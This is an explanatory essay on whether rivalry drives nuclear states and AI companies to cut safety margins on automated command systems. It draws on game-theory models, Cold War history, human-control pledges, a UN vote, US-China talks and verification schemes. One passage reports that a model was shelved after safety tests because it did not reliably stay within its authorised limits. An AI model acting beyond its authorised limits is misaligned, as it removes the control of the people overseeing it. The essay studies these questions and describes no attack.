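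Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it covers prizes worth 12.5 to 262.5. Below that range, the prize is too small to justify deploying, even to beat a rival, and above it the prize justifies the risk. With the more damaging disaster, the upper limit rises to 1,262.5. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a similar result for AI firms, which may keep racing at an expected loss because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

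This contradicts Roussel and colleagues mainly because, in Tan's model, the rival deploys whenever a player holds back, so the two can never both wait. If they did, each would get 0 instead of −130. Tan argues that he models a race already under way, whereas models that result in restraint start before the race begins.

If the rival deploys only with probability r, waiting is worth −200r, and deploying is better only if r is above 65 per cent. If a disaster has a payoff of −5,000, that threshold rises to 93 per cent. A worse disaster therefore does deter a player that thinks its rival might also wait.

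Strategic command also differs from Tan's model because two automated command systems can each start a war. In the model, only the first deployment can cause a disaster, so the slower side's choice adds no danger. In the earlier example, the less careful state's 2 per cent risk is there whether or not the careful state matches it, so that risk doesn't affect whether matching is worthwhile. But matching adds about 1.9 percentage points of risk from the careful state's own system. If a nuclear war counted as a loss of 1,000, matching would have to bring a benefit of about 19 a year to offset that added risk.

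Tan contrasts the race he describes with a nuclear standoff. A state that can retaliate survives by waiting, so the worse a war would be, the larger the gain needed to justify striking first. His result would apply to nuclear command only if a state were almost certain that its rival was about to strike and that waiting would leave it defenceless.

His model includes another motive for haste, which he calls the "saviour premium". A side that considers itself more careful than its rival may deploy first to keep the rival from doing so. Suppose its own deployment is safe 85 per cent of the time and the rival's only 80 per cent. Going first then reduces the expected harm by 50 and costs 10, so the side would deploy even if the technology were worth nothing to it. This motive doesn't apply to command systems, because automating one's own launch process doesn't disable the enemy's. For the same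 reason, a reckless rival exerts less pull in command systems than in the forum post.

### When a laggard gambles and when it waits

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) looks more closely at the state that is behind. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology, moving at random through three levels of knowledge. At each step, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. At the top level, the technology is completely safe. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1.

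In the simplest case, a laggard that waits is certain to lose. Let a be the chance that deploying its crude version either wins the race or causes a disaster, and let δ be the chance that it causes a disaster. Waiting is worth −e, while deploying is worth −δ − (1 − a)e. The laggard therefore gambles if

e × a > δ

If δ is 0.11 and a is 0.5, the laggard gambles when enmity is above 0.22. If a is only 0.2, enmity has to be above 0.55. In the full model, a laggard that waits may also catch up, which changes the threshold but not the form of the condition. The laggard gambles if enmity multiplied by the performance of its crude version is high enough. It waits if it doesn't much mind losing or if its crude version would probably achieve nothing.

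A state that takes risks to compete from behind can become more careful once it catches up. In one example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the most powerful version of a state's AI causes a disaster 11 per cent of the time, and a version one step below that limit only 1 per cent. A laggard can compete only with the risky version, but once it has caught up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands much better. According to the paper, a close race between bitter enemies can therefore be safer than one with a capable laggard, though only under some conditions. Between milder rivals, the danger rises when the laggard draws level.

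One way to apply the model to command systems is to consider how well a crude system would work. A simple automatic trigger might deter an attack almost as well as a sophisticated one, since the attacker only has to believe that it could fire. A state with a bitter enemy, old sensors and vulnerable forces may then expect to gain a great deal from a system it barely understands. The Soviet leaders who approved Perimeter with 1970s electronics were in a fairly similar position.

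### How a safer technology can lead to more disasters

Stafford and colleagues also find that states may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, a response economists call risk compensation. In an example where enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a step ahead of the other, the safest equilibrium depends on how often the most powerful version of the technology causes a disaster.

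If the most powerful version causes a disaster 21 per cent of the time, both states hold back while one is ahead, and they use the weaker version if they draw level. With the paper's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster is then about 4 per cent. If engineers reduce the risk of the most powerful version to 16 per cent, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Further improvements reduce that chance, but even at 5 per cent, the lowest value in the example, the race would end in disaster slightly more often than it did at 21 per cent.

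Very hostile states are more likely to be using the most powerful version of their AI already, in which case making it safer reduces the danger. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between states that had been holding back from using theirs.

Stafford and colleagues warn that better automated nuclear command systems could tempt governments in this way. In the earlier example of a state with vulnerable forces in a crisis, human review caught 44 of every 45 false alarms. If new software halved the number of false alarms and the government therefore dropped the review, mistaken launches would become about 22 times as likely. A government confident in its own engineers could do this even without a rival to copy.

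### Matching and restraint since the 1950s

The United States did not copy Perimeter. This proves little about the system's first years, because American intelligence did not understand the 1984 test. But the United States has kept people in charge of launch decisions in the three decades since Blair published his description of the system in 1993.

The United States had already cut its safety margin in another way. President Eisenhower secretly gave commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, so that a break in communications would not stop them. According to Stafford and colleagues, he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could then start a war. They infer from the secrecy that he wanted to fight more effectively rather than deter an attack. He was responding to a Soviet threat, but the Soviet Union had not delegated such authority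 first.

States have sometimes matched a rival's alert level, but they have often held back. From 1961 to 1968 the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock, while the Soviet Union never kept its bombers on a comparable alert. The United States ended the flights because bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, although missiles had also made the flights less necessary by then. This fits Ord's point that accidents also hurt the state that takes the risk. In October 1973 the United States raised the alert of its forces worldwide during a war in the Middle East. Soviet leaders discussed the move and decided not to respond in kind.

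In 1998 Britain announced that its patrolling submarine would normally need several days' notice to fire, while American and Russian missiles remained ready to launch within minutes. Britain could accept the longer notice because an enemy was unlikely to find the submarine.

States have also matched each other's restraint. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert. About a week later Mikhail Gorbachev announced that 503 Soviet missiles would come off alert too.

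Launch on warning is the best historical case for convergence. Both superpowers had prepared for it by the early 1980s. China long kept its warheads separate from its missiles, but the Pentagon's annual reports now describe it as moving towards launch on warning. Even so, China took decades to move in that direction, and its fear that American weapons could destroy its missiles on the ground explains the change at least as well as imitation.

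Electronic launch locks spread unevenly. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe. Officials then described them publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, and it did develop its own locks. Yet for decades the US Navy had no such locks on its submarine missiles, and Britain has never fitted them to its submarine missiles. One country can therefore have several safety margins at once, which makes it hard to say which one a rival would converge on.

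In most of these cases, a state's own accidents and the vulnerability of its forces explain its safety margin better than its rival's margin does. But these are only the best-known cases, and Eisenhower's order shows that a state can hide a cut to its safety margin for a long time.

### A limited comparison with AI companies

AI companies have recently faced a similar choice. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the close-rival claim, since the company explicitly tied its margin to the size of its lead. It doesn't show that Anthropic adopted the practices of its least careful competitor.

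In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI accepted this delay while its competitors were still releasing new models, which could not happen if competitors always converged on the safety margin of the least careful one.

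Neither decision is much evidence about nuclear forces. A company that delays a product loses some sales but can release it later, and a dangerous product may bring lawsuits and new regulation. The company can also see what its competitors release. A government that suspects a rival of automating its launch decisions usually has no comparable evidence, and it may believe that it could lose the war by delaying.

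## What could keep safety margins from falling?

A government might keep its safety margin because it stops suspecting its rival, because speed would gain it little, or because it expects the rival to match any cut. Diplomats have mostly tried to reduce suspicion, by securing promises that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons.

### The promises

In January 2021 an American commission on AI and national security recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists related statements from all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, though the wording varies a lot.

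| Date | Who | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "Human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2025 | China | Humans take "the ultimate responsibility" and relevant weapons systems stay under human control |
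| February 2026 | India | Decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |
| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role", under strict oversight by the top leadership |

The Russian wording comes from an unofficial machine translation. Pakistan says it supports human control and urges every nuclear state to endorse it.

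Only the Western promises clearly extend to decision-support systems, because they cover informing a decision, which a program does when it ranks threats or options. But the three governments have not said which actions are critical, or how much a person must do to count as involved. The American version of May 2026 drops the phrase "all actions". The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the older policy, and it may well be, though a government could also claim to satisfy it by having one officer read out a briefing that software had written.

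*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that the lack of shared definitions still hinders governance. In December 2024 Russia told the UN that human control was an important constraint, but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define them. Russia is right that the definitions are missing, but the objection is also convenient for it as the country that built Perimeter.

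US Strategic Command already uses AI. In March 2026 its head described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was referring to their use in interpreting large streams of data, which the narrower promises don't cover.

The Russian promise and the latest American one come from national reports to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. In its own report, France also recalled the 2022 commitment. The conference might have agreed on a joint text with one wording, but it ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). The promises therefore remain separate national statements, and each government decides what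 its own means.

### The vote at the United Nations

States without nuclear weapons have tried to turn these promises into a common standard. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system, including any part that uses AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to tell other countries how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allows. The resolution is not legally binding.

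The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea as opponents, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

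*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises states' objections to the resolution. Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. The preamble does mention benefits, but only for disarmament, such as better verification. Pakistan thought the resolution left out other nuclear risks from AI and overlooked how differently states manage their forces.

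The United States had also hardened its position more generally. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it voted against a broader resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. The U.S. delegation said the text risked leading to a global regime with central control over a critical technology.

A suspicious government can learn almost nothing about its rivals from the vote on nuclear command. None of the nine nuclear states supported the measure, and each could have refused either because it plans to automate or because it dislikes instructions from countries without nuclear weapons. India abstained, for example, but told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*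 (2026).

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese talks on AI began badly. An American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 with high hopes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), but the Chinese side dismissed its worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally suspects a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

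Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed, when they met in Lima that November, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An official Chinese summary said the same, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The text covers only that decision, although the Los Angeles Times describes the deal as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Writing for RSIS a year later, Mennesson and Harjani judged it unrealistic to expect the two countries to limit AI in the rest of the system.

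They also thought any further step unlikely in the short term, but the two governments were talking again within months. Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, had alarmed both. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. In September they added a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and agreed to hold the next exchange by the end of November. The White House did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek site InfoCom.

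In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. He says the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident in nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. The channel could help after an incident, but it wouldn't reveal what either side had automated.

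It is unclear whether the formal exchange due by November took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the two countries had established the dialogue. He expected that sharing methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" was still to come. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in person in Shenzhen on 19 November.

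Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This wording is broader than the Lima statement because it covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because an officer who can only veto a machine's decision is still "involved".

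VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement appears in no written statement from the meeting. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had proposed working together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", quoted in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence contains no promise about how they would run their command systems.

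### Why a leader might keep the promise

A government that promises to leave the launch decision to its leader gives up little, since doing so takes only a few minutes. This weakens the objection that such promises bind only the states that keep them, which critics say would slow down a careful government while a dishonest one automated in secret.

Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep that choice. If a machine can launch weapons without them, an engineer, a hacker or a rebellious general might take it over. Some official statements reflect this concern. Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons, Russia emphasises oversight by its highest leaders, and China says human control should prevent unauthorised actions.

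But this motive only gives leaders a reason to protect their own authority. A ruler who fears a coup could keep the final decision and still use software to replace the duty teams who check the information behind it. The promise is therefore more believable for the launch itself than for the warning and advice that come before it.

A law can make a promise harder to abandon. Congress put its policy statement on "positive human actions" in section 1638 of its defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, but that statement covers how the forces carry out a president's decision, not how software informs it. In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House proposed a stronger bill, which Congress did not pass. It would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

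Writing safety rules into law matters more now that the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in statute. If Congress set a minimum testing period for warning software by law, the board could not waive it. A foreign government could also read the law and would know that repealing it required a public vote, but it couldn't see whether officers obeyed it.

### What inspectors could check

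*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, stresses that limits on AI would be hard to verify and recommends that states set limits for themselves instead. Inspectors could not rule out a second, hidden system or a plan to switch to automatic mode in a crisis, but they could check some of the human side of a command system.

States could invite foreign observers to nuclear warning exercises, as European states have done for large conventional exercises for decades. Observers could time how long officers took to assess an alarm and note whether they consulted raw sensor data. The officers would have to be able to do the job without the software, which is hard to fake if they never practise, although a state could have them work more slowly than usual while observers were present.

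States could also exchange their written procedures and personnel rules, such as how many officers must be on duty and who may question an alert. Inspectors could compare these with staff rosters and training records, or ask a randomly chosen officer an unexpected question. A roster can't show whether three officers really assess a warning or just accept what the screen displays. But a state that had cut a shift from ten people to two would have trouble hiding it from an inspector in the room.

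Technical attestation could show that a program had not changed. A hash function turns a program of any length into a short number, and altering even one character of the program almost certainly changes the number. A security chip in a warning computer could calculate this number whenever the program starts and sign the result. A rival that recorded the number in March could then confirm in June that the same program was running, without reading the code. The number wouldn't reveal what the program does, and it would change with every legitimate update. Both countries would have to trust the chip, and neither would want the other to build it.

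A joint warning centre could give Russian and American officers a second source to check an alarm against, though it wouldn't show whether either side had automated its response. The two countries ran a temporary one in Colorado around New Year 2000, where Russian and American officers monitored American missile-warning data together in case the millennium computer bug caused a false alarm. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but they never opened it.

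Even weak checks can help if the suspicion isn't too strong. In the stag hunt discussed earlier, a state automates if it thinks the chance that its rival has done so is above one third. Suppose it puts that chance at 40 per cent, and then observes an exercise. A rival that has kept people in charge always passes, and one that has automated manages to pass half the time. After a pass, the chance that the rival has automated is

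(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 25 per cent

so the state holds back. A pledge that every rival would sign, honest or not, would leave the estimate at 40 per cent. In this example, a check is good enough if it exposes an automated rival slightly more than a quarter of the time. If the state's initial estimate were 80 per cent, the check would have to expose more than seven in eight.

### From a principle to rules

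Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 would make human control more specific. In September Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the principle of a human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient". He wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

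Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He added that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without them, it is hard to tell which decisions most need a rule.

A useful rule would probably have to apply well before the launch decision. For instance, a state could require two officers to check every serious warning against data that the AI has not processed before anyone passes the warning to the president. This would address the weakness left by the narrower promises, and the state could test it in an exercise. A state could also adopt the rule even if its rival did not, because it would still reduce the risk of the state's own false alarms. However, the check takes time, and a state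 with vulnerable forces may be unwilling to wait.

A firebreak that stops a mistaken escalation might also stop a real order, and an enemy that knew how it worked could try to trigger it. The futures exchange that paused trading in 2010 could accept an unnecessary five-second pause, but a nuclear state would worry about the "always" half of its always/never requirement. It would probably accept a firebreak more readily on conventional systems that might strike nuclear forces by mistake than on the launch system itself.

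### Making speed worth less

A state whose forces can survive an attack has less reason to care whether its rival is faster. In the stag hunt, if survivable forces and communications cut the loss for being the only unarmed side from 1 to 0.5, the state would arm only if its suspicion passed 75 per cent, rather than one third. If the loss were below 0.4, the state would hold back even with proof that its rival had automated, so this remedy works even when verification fails.

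Kimball suggests that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation and agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Since 1998, India has put forward a UN resolution on reducing nuclear danger that calls for taking weapons off high alert. It also said in October 2026 that it was prepared to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement.

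A promise not to strike first gives no security to a rival that doubts it. Physical steps are more convincing. If a state stores its warheads away from its missiles, it needs time to put them back, and a satellite may see the trucks carrying them. The main objection is that both sides might rush to put them back in a crisis, each fearing that the other would finish first. That danger is smaller if each side also has nuclear-armed submarines at sea, because the state that finished second could still retaliate.

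### Restraint backed by a threat

A state that trusts nobody's promises might still hold back if cheating would end its rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh show how this could work in their model of two firms. In one equilibrium, the firms follow what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy. Each firm "paces", developing only as fast as safety knowledge improves, as long as it has seen the other do the same. If either firm departs from this, both race at top speed forever.

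The trigger works only if each firm does at least as well when both pace forever as when both race forever. The threat must also be credible, which it is at moderate levels of danger, because a firm that expects the other to race does best by racing too.

A firm can't respond to cheating it hasn't discovered. Suppose progress stays hidden for a time L, top speed is 1, and safety knowledge advances at speed g. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. Both then race at top speed, so the lead never shrinks, and the cheater earns higher profits until a disaster ends them.

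The table applies their formulas to the growth rates from the earlier example, where g is 0.5. It adds a discount rate of 3 and a constant rate of disaster whenever technology is ahead of safety knowledge. Pacing is worth 0.400 in every row.

| Rate of disaster | Value of cheating if discovered at once | Value of cheating if discovered after one unit of time | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
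|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.465 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.427 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.61 |

The units of time are arbitrary, but the comparison between rows is informative. A firm never gains by cheating if its rival discovers it at once, but always gains here if discovery takes a full unit. As the danger rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the longest delay at which firms still hold back becomes about seven times as long. When the danger is 1 or more, they hold back however long the delay, because a firm gains nothing by racing even if its rival never responds.

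Quick discovery makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Joint racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the delay before discovery, so restraint still requires the firms to expect it from each other.

To shorten the delay in discovery, Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator follow each company's internal work. No nuclear power is likely to give an outsider that kind of access to its command systems. The Soviet Union rehearsed Perimeter in 1984, and almost nine years passed before Blair explained what the test had been. If discovery takes that long, the threat of a response may not deter much, and restraint would depend on each state's fear of its own system.

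However, a hidden lead in automation may not last as long as the lead in the model. In the model, a firm that has fallen behind can never catch up with a rival moving at the same top speed, but a state that discovered its rival's automation could install similar software within months. The cheater would benefit mainly if a war happened before its rival caught up.

A state that threatens to answer a rival's automation by cutting its own checks may not be believed, because doing so would raise its own risk of an accidental war. It could instead threaten something less harmful to itself, such as suspending trade talks or building more submarines. In the model, after a delay, a firm sees exactly what its rival did, but intelligence about software would be much less certain. Under a grim trigger, a single mistaken report would end restraint permanently. Governments would do better to ask for an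 explanation first, perhaps through an incident channel.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A state that is behind may need an incentive to hold back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager, who also worked on *Safety Not Guaranteed*, propose a trade. In their model, the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons.

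A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both sides could gain if the laggard drops out in return for some of the leader's knowledge. Suppose that winning a race is worth 1, that the laggard has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and that the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a disaster worth 0 to both. Racing is then worth 0.24 to the laggard (0.8 × 0.3) and 0.56 to the leader (0.8 × 0.7). If the laggard drops out, the leader gets 1, minus whatever it loses by sharing. Both are better off if the shared knowledge is worth more than 0.24 to the laggard and sharing it reduces the leader's payoff by less than 0.44.

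The leader could promise money instead of sharing knowledge, but it might stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal. Stafford and Trager find that this threat can make the bargain work even when a promise to pay would not be credible. The bargain also doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly, which is useful when the forbidden technology is software.

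When the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A plausible reason is that a laggard far behind cannot make a serious threat, while one close behind might use any shared knowledge to overtake. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, and he thinks this complicates any talks. It is hard to judge whether that gap is the right size for a bargain, because both governments keep their military systems secret.

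The leading country might share methods for recognising false alarms, or data on how sensors fail, if its rival agreed not to build an automatic launch system. The leading country would be safer if its rival made fewer mistakes. But the same knowledge could help the rival hide a real attack, so the leading country would have to choose carefully what to share. The politics are also unfavourable, because Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China.

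The receiving state may be just as wary. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, and American officials considered offering electronic launch locks as well. They held back partly for legal reasons, and Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. Pakistan did accept equipment such as night-vision goggles and radiation detectors, which it could use without letting Americans near its warheads.
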